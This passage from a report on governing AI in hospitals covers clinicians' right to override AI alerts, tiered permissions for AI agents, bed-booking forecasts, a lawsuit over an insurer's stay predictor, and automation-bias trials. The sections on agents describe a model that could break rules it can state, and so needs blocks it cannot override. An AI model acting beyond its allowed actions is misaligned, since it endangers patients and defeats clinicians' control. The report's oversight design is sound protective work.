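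*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* advises nurses to override an AI recommendation if the patient's clinical signs contradict it. Of the 31 professionals who reviewed the framework, 29 rated its human oversight component as relevant, but the framework as a whole scored 0.78 for relevance, below the 0.90 threshold its developers had set.

The lopsided rule takes up too much staff time if the alert fires too often. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy required staff to evaluate every alert, which took nurses away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser said it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems. If the hypothetical alert produced eight high scores on a ward each night and each examination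 took ten minutes, nurses would spend 80 minutes on them. With 40 high scores, they would spend nearly seven hours. The hospital has to consider the number of night staff when it sets the paging threshold.

### When nobody senior is available

In the earlier hypothetical case, a patient looks grey but has a low score, and a busy junior doctor tells the nurse by phone to wait. Under the rules above, the doctor can't rely on the score. He has to come, send someone else, or admit that he can't do either. If nobody can arrive within 15 minutes, the nurse rings the senior doctor on call. If that doctor doesn't answer within five minutes, she calls the hospital's emergency response team. She doesn't need permission for either call or have to prove that the score is wrong.

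A small hospital may have no such team at night. Its matrix should list the treatments a nurse can start under standing orders, which doctor to call at home, and when to call an ambulance to transfer the patient. An entry such as "Escalate to a senior clinician" doesn't help the nurse if no senior clinician is in the building.

Hospitals also need to monitor whether staff meet time limits. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications* describes an American system of 34 acute-care hospitals that wanted nurses to notify a provider within 60 minutes of a sepsis alert. How often nurses did so varied between the hospitals.

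### Protecting the person who overrides

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1979 will require health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed providers' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law will also bar AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence.

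A second bill, AB 2575, would have given staff more specific protection. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have authorised workers to override an AI output when acting within their scope of practice and banned retaliation based solely on an override. The ban would also have covered workers who relied on the output. Hospitals and developers that were sued over a harmful tool could not have used a clinician's failure to override it as a defence.

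National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make care decisions. Hospitals may intend to use AI this way, but Hart says a colleague told him to follow the alert. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but commended its aims and asked legislators to try again.

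Two U.S. senators introduced the *Right to Override Act* in October 2025. It would require organisations to have a policy that lets health professionals override an AI output promptly. A hospital can write such a policy without waiting for a law. A sensible policy would protect anyone who overrides or follows an output in good faith, within their scope of practice, and records a reason. Without that protection, a nurse who has the authority to override an output may be too worried about her job to do so.

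### Setting limits for agents

An AI agent can act before anyone reads its output, so its row in the matrix has to specify actions as well as decisions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* sorts these by risk. An agent may monitor laboratory values, identify missing tests and prepare draft notes by itself. A clinician must confirm moderate-risk actions, such as a proposed change to a medicine or an additional test. Only a clinician may make high-risk decisions, such as starting immunosuppressive drugs or changing a dialysis prescription in ways that could affect blood pressure.

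The paper also recommends hard-coded limits that the model cannot override, such as blocking potassium prescriptions if a patient's blood potassium is above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre. A language model might be able to state this rule and still break it, because its outputs are probabilistic. Separate, ordinary software can check the potassium level and reject the order every time it is too high. This check depends on current data, so a missing or outdated potassium result should block the order too.

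The nephrology proposal, like the scheme for physicians, is conceptual and has little trial evidence. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists autonomy thresholds and escalation rules for agents among the matters that remain unclear.

### Widening and narrowing an agent's permissions

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of autonomy. At the first level, a system only monitors and alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations that people review, and at the third, it takes part directly in a few clearly defined tasks under continued supervision. A system moves up a level only after there is evidence that it behaves safely and stably.

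WellSpan Health has similarly widened the work of Ana, a voice agent it developed with Hippocratic AI. Ana began in 2024 by phoning patients about bowel cancer screening. Wicklund (2024) reports in *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don't See* that a nurse was on the line for the first 100 calls. For the next thousand, the plan was for a nurse to review each call within a few hours. WellSpan was also giving Ana a second task, preparing patients for a colonoscopy.

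The number of reviewed calls limits what a hospital can conclude. If a nurse found no serious errors in 100 calls, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 error-free calls, that upper limit would fall to about 0.3%. WellSpan Health's *WellSpan expands Hippocratic AI partnership to enhance operations and patient experience* (2026) reports that Ana handles more than 160,000 calls a month. At that volume, a 0.3% error rate would mean about 480 calls with serious errors each month. Hospitals also can't infer much about riskier work from screening calls. WellSpan plans to use Ana for follow-up after discharge, where a patient might mention chest pain, and each new use will go through its governance process.

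According to the AHA account, WellSpan's chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, said a human reviews every interaction before the agent, Ana, gains more autonomy. Ana's calls now total more than 7,000 hours a month. Listening to all of them would take about 44 people working 160 hours each, so full review is probably realistic for a new use but not for routine calls. CommonSpirit instead has a fixed limit, under which a clinician will always stand between the AI tool and the patient for any autonomous diagnosis or action.

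The constructed follow-up agent could combine fixed limits with permissions that change:

| Action | Current permission | What could widen it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a routine appointment in five named clinics | Automatic | 1,000 bookings without a serious error, before adding a clinic | One serious error returns that clinic's bookings to staff confirmation |
| Draft an order for a blood test | A clinician confirms each one | A trial for that test, followed by board approval | Clinicians reject more than 5% of drafts in a month, so drafting stops for that test |
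| Order a test that the patient has refused | Forbidden, and blocked in software | Nothing, unless the patient changes their mind | Not applicable |
| Tell a patient what an abnormal result means | Forbidden | Nothing | Not applicable |

Permissions should be harder to widen than to narrow. Any clinician who finds a serious booking error could immediately return the affected clinic to staff confirmation, but only the original approver could restore automatic booking. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, because the drafts may be good or busy clinicians may be confirming them without reading them.

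California's AB 1979 makes a similar distinction between the agent's two jobs. Its definition of clinical decision support excludes booking and cancelling appointments, to the extent that this work doesn't require a professional licence. Ordering a test generally does require one, so a California hospital would be unwise to let the agent order tests without a clinician's confirmation, however good its record.

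### What the patient decides

A patient who can make their own decisions has the final say on whether to accept a treatment or test. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also leaves the final choice to the patient when that choice depends on their values or preferences. A pianist with cancer might accept a slightly higher chance of relapse in return for a lower dose that is less likely to numb her fingers. An AI draft that is correct for the goal it was given may still be wrong for her. In this row, the oncologist decides which doses are medically acceptable and the patient chooses between them.

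Patients can question the AI's part in a decision only if they know it was used. Under the framework, a brief mention that the clinician used AI and reviewed the result is enough for low-risk uses such as a summary. For a diagnosis, a treatment plan or a change of medicine, the framework recommends telling the patient that AI supported the analysis, that the physician reviewed it, that uncertainty or other interpretations remain, and that the patient may ask questions or decline the AI's involvement where law and ethics allow.

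Legal duties to disclose AI use vary. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* notes that some American states require providers or health plans to tell patients when they use AI in care or claims. California passed a law in September 2026 that requires large businesses to disclose their customer service chatbots, but Holland & Knight says it exempts hospital communications about health care. The state's existing rule on clinical messages written by generative AI still applies. A hospital that wants one standard for all its tools will have to set it above the legal minimum.

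Patients who refuse to speak to an AI agent have not refused care, and they should still be able to book the appointment through a person. WellSpan tells patients that Ana is an AI, and it had to add a way for them to ask not to be called again. The human alternative must also be available in the patient's language. Of the first 455 Spanish-speaking patients Ana contacted, 15% agreed to screening, compared with 6% of English speakers. If the only alternative were an English-speaking clerk, many of the Spanish speakers would have little choice.

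Some refusals are harder to carry out. The deterioration alert in the constructed example scores everyone on the ward, and the software may have no setting to exclude one patient. The hospital should check this before promising an opt-out. If the patient can be excluded, the ward can use routine observations instead. If not, the doctor can tell the patient and agree to make decisions without the score.

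When a patient refuses a test, the refusal must also reach the follow-up agent in a form it can use. A sentence in a clinic letter may not be enough, because the agent could overlook it and the hard-coded block cannot read free text, so the clinician has to enter the refusal in a structured field, with the test and the date. The patient can change their mind at any time, so the record also needs a way to remove the block.

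### Rules and urgent care

Clinicians can reasonably object that these rules will slow them down in emergencies. Pan, Liu and Liu acknowledge that verification, attestation and team review can delay urgent care and add to alert fatigue if hospitals apply them too widely. Their framework also treats time pressure as one reason for a second review, even though it may leave no time for one.

One proposal for emergencies is to let clinicians act first and review the case later. If there is time for a quick check, the review can be a brief confirmation in which each person knows their role. If there isn't, the clinician acts, and colleagues review the documented decision afterwards. The nephrology proposal suggests that intensive care may need stricter approval thresholds than the monitoring of chronic disease. This is compatible with letting clinicians act first if the strict limits apply to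 what an AI may do by itself and the emergency exception applies to what a clinician may do.

A matrix can make this practical by specifying a default action for each row, to be taken if nobody answers in time. The default should be the safer mistake:

| Constructed case | Default if nobody answers | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Worried nurse, low alert score | Call the emergency team | The ward's senior nurse and doctor, the next working day |
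| Disputed chemotherapy dose | Hold the drug | A second oncologist, before the next dose slot |
| Agent finds a dangerous result and cannot reach the clinician | Place no order, and phone the doctor on call | The clinic's lead doctor, the next working day |

Defaults cannot cover every case, because a patient who is bleeding heavily may need a drug that is not in the matrix, and the doctor should give it. Hart's case also shows that acting quickly is not always safer, because the default in that emergency department was the fluid that Hart thought would harm the patient. Default treatments therefore need exceptions for patients like her, and the bedside nurse must be able to pause them while calling for help.

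Staff might misuse the emergency exception by labeling routine cases as urgent to avoid a second review, or they might hesitate to use it when a patient needs it. Whoever reviews the case later should ask what the clinician knew at the time and whether waiting would have been dangerous. If one ward uses the exception every night, the most likely explanation may be that it has too few senior staff on duty to carry out the reviews the matrix requires.

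## Who decides on beds, staffing, money and personnel

A clinical decision usually concerns one patient and has a named professional who answers for it, whereas a manager's decision often affects many people. When a bed manager books tomorrow's admissions, she affects the people coming in, the patients whose beds they will take, the queue in the emergency department and the nurses on the receiving wards. No single professional answers for what happens to each of them. Any harm to patients is also indirect, so it is hard to trace. If a cancer operation is delayed by a month because no bed was free, the patient's notes will probably record the bed shortage but not the forecast that led to it.

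A matrix therefore has to record both who sets the rule for these decisions and who applies it in each case. The rows below are constructed examples.

| Decision | What the AI may do | Who sets the rule | Who decides on the day | Who can refuse or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed allocation | Forecast free beds and suggest who could fill them | Chief operating officer, with the senior medical officer's and chief nurse's agreement | Bed manager | The receiving ward's nurse in charge, if the ward can't safely take the patient |
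| Discharge planning | Predict a date and list unfinished tasks | Senior medical officer | Treating clinician | The patient and the nurse in charge |
| Nurse rostering | Draft the roster | Chief nurse for minimum staffing; a nursing council for sharing nights and weekends | Ward manager | Any nurse, through the council |
| Theatre scheduling | Predict how long operations will take and propose a list | Chief operating officer and head of surgery | Surgeon for clinical priority; theatre manager for times | Surgeon or anaesthetist, on safety grounds |
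| Billing and coding | Suggest codes and show the supporting text | Chief finance officer | A trained coder | The treating clinician, the patient or the insurer |
| Hiring | Sort applications by published criteria | Head of human resources | The hiring manager | The applicant |
| Dismissal | Supply attendance records, with no score or recommendation | Head of human resources | A named manager, with an executive's agreement | The employee, on appeal to someone who took no part |
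| Large purchase or service closure | Forecast demand and cost | The board | The board | Clinicians, through the medical advisory committee, and the public |

The personnel rows must also meet employment law, which in some places requires a human decision or notice to workers.

The billing row needs a human coder partly because an AI coding tool may carry over errors from AI-written notes. Watts and colleagues list billing anomalies from such notes among a hospital's compliance risks. They also report that Ontario's auditor general examined 20 AI scribe systems approved by the province and found that 45% fabricated clinical information. If a scribe recorded an examination that never happened, a coding tool could bill for it. The coder would see a note that supported the code, so the treating clinician also needs a way to challenge the bill.

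### Whether bed and staffing tools are low-risk

The Osler guide puts bed allocation, surgical scheduling, staff scheduling and billing in tier 1, the lowest tier, which needs only the chief information officer's approval.

Watts and colleagues argue that such tools make no direct clinical decisions and bring quick benefits. Ontario has told its hospitals to plan for funding increases of 2% a year, but its Financial Accountability Office found that they need 4% to maintain current services. More than 73,000 Ontarians have waited longer than recommended for surgery. Spending six months reviewing a useful bed tool therefore also harms patients.

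Clinicians' own estimates are also often inconsistent and imprecise, according to *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems* (Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that knowing discharge numbers in advance could help hospitals shorten the wait for a bed in the emergency department, for example by transferring simpler cases to a neighbouring hospital.

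A tool can harm patients without making a clinical decision. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani et al., 2022) examined appointment scheduling using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Software that predicts missed appointments tends to double-book the patients with the highest predicted risk, and if both patients in a slot arrive, one has to wait. The paper showed that this method made Black patients wait longer on average, and that including equal waiting among the scheduler's goals could remove the disparity.

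Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that software used to select American patients for extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The software used predicted cost as a measure of need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients at the same level of illness. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

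Neither study covered hospital beds or nurse rosters, so they don't show how common such bias is there. But a tool for allocating beds could have a similar bias. People who live alone may stay in hospital longer because they have to wait for home care. If a hospital used predicted length of stay to choose whom to admit for surgery, it could repeatedly make these patients wait longer.

A hospital using the Osler scheme would probably miss this. The scheme's sample policy requires all AI to perform fairly across demographic groups, but the hospital must track adverse events, staff overrides and performance by group only for clinical tools. For operational tools, it must set adoption targets and track efficiency, unauthorised AI use and how many staff use each approved tool. The hypothetical discharge predictor could do well on all these measures while some patients went home too early. The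 policy also limits its override requirement to tools with a direct clinical application.

The guide's grading is inconsistent too. It puts software that predicts readmission in tier 2 but treats predictive discharge planning as operational, although both can influence when a patient goes home.

Tier 1 is reasonable for a tool that forecasts totals, such as tomorrow's number of free beds, but too low for one that predicts individual patients' discharge dates or ranks patients. Moving the predictor to tier 2 on the operational route would help less than it seems, because that route still requires no clinical endorsement. It would be better for the hospital to leave approval with the chief information officer and add three conditions: endorsement by the senior medical officer, a check of the errors for different patient groups, and a record of every refused discharge date. For a rostering tool,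 the endorsement should come from the chief nurse rather than the senior medical officer.

The American College of Healthcare Executives' *Healthcare Leaders and the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests tailored ethical guidelines for AI tools used in billing, scheduling and staffing. It also advises hospitals to tell patients when AI significantly influences how they are prioritised.

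### How many admissions to book

Suppose the example predictor lists 20 patients as going home tomorrow, and its precision is 80%, meaning that 80% of the patients it lists do go home that day. The hospital can expect 16 free beds. If the bed office books 20 admissions, an average of four patients will have no bed when they arrive.

Booking 16 only partly solves the problem, because 16 is an average. The next table assumes that each discharge succeeds or fails independently and that no other beds become free.

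| Admissions booked | Days when at least one patient has no bed | Average patients without a bed per day | Average beds left empty per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 79% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 37% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 14 | 9% | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Real discharges are not independent. If the pharmacy falls behind or patient transport breaks down, many discharges fail together, so the bad days are worse than the table suggests. But some patients the predictor didn't list will go home and free extra beds. The hospital should therefore check the table against its own records.

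Garber and Okhrin (2025), in *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction*, argue that the usual accuracy measures often fail to show managers what a model means for bed capacity. A precision of 80%, for example, looks less impressive when converted into cancelled operations. *Forecasting Surgical Bed Utilization* more usefully reports its errors in beds. Its models cut the error for forecasts two weeks ahead from about 43 beds to 25, but the same-day error was still about 23. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

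The choice between 14 and 18 admissions is a value judgment about how many empty beds the hospital will accept to avoid turning patients away. The chief operating officer should make it because they are responsible for both waiting times and cancellations. The senior medical officer and the chief nurse should have to agree, since their staff will look after any patients left on trolleys. The vendor shouldn't make the choice through a default setting.

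The bed manager can then book fewer admissions than the limit whenever she thinks it wise, for example during a snowstorm. She should need permission from the executive on call to exceed the limit. The limit should fall if the predictor gets worse. At 70% precision, booking 16 admissions would leave an average of more than two patients without a bed.

According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, bed forecasts inform staff rosters and elective surgery lists as well as bed use, although few hospitals have adopted formal prediction models outside research. If a hospital used one forecast for all three, an underestimate of demand could leave a ward short of beds and nurses on the same day.

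### Who may release a bed

In an earlier constructed case, the bed office promised an elderly patient's bed on Wednesday, before her doctor had decided whether she could leave on Thursday. These rules would bring the doctor's decision forward:

- The bed office may use the predicted date for planning, but may not promise a bed because of it.
- By 4 p.m. on the day before, the treating clinician marks each listed discharge as likely, uncertain or refused. The bed office may promise only the likely beds, up to the booking limit.
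- The nurse in charge releases the bed once the patient has left the ward. Only then may the bed manager send someone to it.

The treating clinician must still be able to refuse the discharge on Thursday morning, even if this means cancelling an operation. She has examined the patient and is answerable for the discharge. The predictor uses what staff have recorded, so it may have no information about a fall in the night or a daughter who can no longer help at home. The clinician shouldn't need the bed manager's permission to refuse. The executive on call, not the clinician, should have to find another bed for the surgical patient.

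Clinicians probably sometimes hold on to beds for poor reasons, such as avoiding the work of a new admission. If a clinician refuses a discharge two days in a row, the bed manager could ask a senior colleague in the same specialty to review the case, but could not overrule the clinician.

Many discharge delays have nothing to do with the clinician. *Developing a decision support tool to predict delayed discharge from hospitals* (Pahlevani, Rajabi and colleagues, 2025) covers patients in Nova Scotia who no longer need acute care but face barriers to leaving. Even if a predictor correctly identified such a patient as medically ready, the bed would stay occupied. The matrix should send these cases to whoever can arrange a care home place or home carers, because pressing the doctor to sign the discharge won't help.

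### When a forecast becomes a target

The best-known dispute over length-of-stay predictions involves American insurers rather than hospitals. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

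For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied only to the average stay, it gave staff a reason to end care on the predicted date. A target like this also makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, because if staff end each stay on the predicted date, the predictions will match the actual stays almost perfectly, whatever the patients needed.

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose rehabilitation coverage ended after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to deny care. UnitedHealth disputes that the tool makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on this. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's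 denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

The evidence does not establish the reported "90% error rate". According to the newsletter, the complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could have a higher or lower error rate, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

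The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care, and of how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. It must also produce documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the source code. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Humana faces a similar class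 action over the same tool, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

A hospital could create the same incentive, without denying anyone insurance, by ranking ward managers on how many patients left on the date the constructed predictor gave. Wards would improve their ranking partly by arranging transport and medicines sooner, which is good, and partly by pressing doctors to discharge people who weren't ready. The matrix should therefore bar anyone from using predicted dates to judge the performance of staff or wards. If the chief executive wants shorter stays, the hospital can set a target for the average stay and report readmissions and refused discharges beside it.

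### Nurses who negotiate an AI roster

Hospitals have more time to discuss rosters than bed assignments, because managers can draft rosters weeks ahead. *AI-Mediated Participation and People Sustainability* (Virgillito and Ledda, 2026) examines a 192-bed private hospital in Italy that had high nurse turnover and growing conflict over shifts. The hospital introduced Dream-Shift, an AI system that drafts rosters from staffing requirements and nurses' preferences. A Nursing Practice Council then discussed the drafts and negotiated changes.

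The researchers observed six council meetings of 60 to 90 minutes between March and September 2025. They also analysed draft rosters, minutes and other documents, recorded informal comments on the wards, and looked at staffing figures that the hospital already collected.

Requests for particular weekends off repeatedly conflicted with a fair rotation of night shifts. In one case, the draft roster satisfied most preferences, but the system showed that granting one nurse's weekend request would concentrate night shifts on a few colleagues in the following weeks. The nurses decided who would take the extra nights, and the council agreed a temporary swap and a compensation rule, such as priority in the next roster.

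Nurses said they understood their shifts better, even when they didn't get the ones they wanted. The earlier drafts also made it easier to plan life outside work. Ward managers, who had taken the blame for every unpopular shift, spent more time explaining constraints and helping staff find alternatives.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one hospital in the early months of a new system, with no comparison group. Virgillito and Ledda make no causal claims and did not measure an effect on turnover. The council might have improved matters with an ordinary spreadsheet. The hospital also had open leadership and an experienced nursing staff, which many hospitals with rostering disputes lack.

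The arrangement is still a good model for a matrix row, with one addition for disagreements that the council can't resolve. In the constructed row, the ward manager settles these and gives written reasons. Neither the manager nor the council may go below the chief nurse's minimum staffing.

### Manager, executive or board

Hospitals have little published guidance on how much money or how many people an AI-supported decision must involve before it goes to a higher level. The Osler template leaves the financial threshold for notifying the board blank, but says that a major capital decision outside approved limits typically requires immediate escalation. The Doncaster trust has limits of £500,000 and £1 million, but it wrote them for contracts.

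A hospital could start with these illustrative thresholds. A manager makes the decision if less than $100,000 a year is at stake and fewer than 50 people a year could lose out. An executive makes decisions involving up to $1 million and 1,000 people a year, and the board makes any larger ones. If the amount of money and the number of people fall under different levels, the higher level applies. A decision that the hospital can't reverse within three months moves up one level.

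| Constructed decision | Money per year | People who could lose out per year | Reversible within three months? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two nurses' weekends | None | 2 | Yes | Manager |
| Book 16 admissions for every 20 predicted discharges | Under $1 million | About 255 | Yes | Executive |
| Book 20 admissions for every 20 predicted discharges | Under $1 million | About 1,460 | Yes | Board |
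| Let a coding tool add $12 to each of 50,000 insurers' bills | $600,000 | Few, as insurers pay | Yes | Executive |
| Dismiss one employee | Under $100,000 | 1 | No | Executive |
| Buy a $900,000 scanner | $900,000 | Few | No | Board |
| Close the maternity ward | $6 million | 1,500 | No | Board |

The figures for bed bookings are the average daily shortage multiplied by 365. The annual total matters because each day's bookings look small. The same is true of the coding change, since nobody would escalate a $12 difference on one bill. Managers could also avoid a threshold by splitting a decision, such as closing two beds at a time until a whole ward has closed, so the hospital should add together all decisions with the same purpose.

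The thresholds apply to rules and exceptional decisions. Once the chief operating officer sets the booking limit, the bed manager doesn't need approval for each day's admissions.

The decision to close a service belongs to the board, even if closure saves little money. Watts and colleagues cite a 2025 case, *Abbott v. London Health Sciences Centre*, in which Ontario's Court of Appeal affirmed that hospital boards have broad discretion to define the services their hospitals provide. An AI forecast can influence that decision long before the directors vote. Suppose a hospital cuts its maternity ward's opening hours, and some women go elsewhere. A model trained on the following year's admissions predicts falling demand, and management uses the prediction to recommend closure. The directors should ask who checked the forecast and what it would be without the shorter hours.

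The chief information officer's approval of the forecasting tool allows managers to use it, but gives them no authority to close the ward.

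## Whether the human reviewer really decides

The main objection to a decision-authority matrix is that it can name a human decider while the software determines the outcome. Suppose the example discharge-date predictor lists 20 patients as going home tomorrow. Just before the deadline, a doctor who has examined only four of them marks all 20 discharges as likely. She has followed the matrix and her name is on every entry, but the software determined the decision for the 16 patients she had not examined.

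### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer an economic theory of how this happens. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one to a superior, who has the right to choose. The superior can investigate too, but that takes effort. If she learns enough to compare the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she rubber-stamps the recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

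Let E be the probability that the superior is well informed, and e the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate's recommendation settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × e. A third number, α, measures how closely their interests agree: the subordinate's favourite project gives the superior, on average, a fraction α of what her own favourite would. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the superior can expect this share of the best possible result:

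E + (1 − E) × e × α

The theory is about people, but it also fits a clinician who reviews AI outputs. Say a doctor properly examines 30% of cases, the software always makes a recommendation (so e is 1), and following it blindly gives 90% of the best result. The software's output then settles 70% of cases, and the doctor can expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 93% of the best result. If she examined twice as many cases, she would get 96%. Doubling the work adds only three points, so a busy doctor has a sensible reason to rubber-stamp a good tool, although these averages don't show the rare output that could kill a patient.

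Software also differs from the subordinate in the model, who admits when he has learned nothing and recommends no project. Many AI tools produce a score even when the data are poor, so the doctor gets no warning that she should investigate.

Real authority can shift to the subordinate without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole list several causes, including urgency and overload, which leaves the superior little time for each decision. They give the example of company directors who don't look into the annual report until it arrives, when they usually have to approve it. A doctor who reviews an AI recommendation minutes before the decision is due is in the same position.

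Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that gives the final say to either a person or an AI. The person can work to find out which option is better, but has less reason to do so if the AI's choice will usually prevail. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this drop in effort to people falling asleep at the wheel. An organisation that needs the person's effort may therefore do better to give the person authority, even if the AI's choices fit its aims more closely. It may even do better to spend less on making the AI reliable.

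The model suggests that a hospital should check its reviewers again after a tool improves, because they may have stopped checking its output. This does not justify buying a worse alert to keep nurses attentive. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, had raised a related limit, that a person's judgment may get worse as they monitor more kinds of situation. Both are theories about incentives and do not measure what clinicians do.

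### When the advice is wrong

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
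|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how well a real product works. A commercial tool should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so fewer patients would be harmed, but radiologists would also have fewer chances to learn that the tool can be wrong.

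Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

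The physicians who saw the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors didn't affect their work on the three cases without them, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

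Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals which suggests that it is, since incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The paper also reports that correct recommendations raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. This probably refers to the odds, since no probability above 10% can rise tenfold. Ten times the odds would raise a 50% chance of a correct decision to 91%.

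The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Both conditions apply to a junior doctor on a night shift who knows a patient only from a score read out over the phone.

The evidence that showing the software's reasoning protects reviewers from its errors is weak. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a second time after seeing a model's response, and a third time after seeing its chain of reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so they indicate little more than the direction of the effect. *Cognitive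 reshaping* also warns that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

Deferring too little to the AI also harms patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 American physicians, half of whom could use a large language model as well as their usual references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

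The physicians therefore had access to better answers than the ones they gave. Some may have rejected a correct diagnosis, and others may have asked the model a poor question. A hospital that told its doctors only to distrust the software would make them reject correct diagnoses more often. The model in this trial is also old, and if newer models outperform doctors by a wider margin, unjustified rejection would do more harm.

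*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later randomised trial found a modest improvement in physicians' performance, and that benefits may be greater when staff have had AI training. Its own simulation, in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient, also found signs of overreliance.

Breast screening is the strongest example of AI improving real decisions. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports on about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading,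 and did 44% less reading. The software openly took over one defined decision, the number of readers, and a radiologist still read every mammogram.

### Loss of skill

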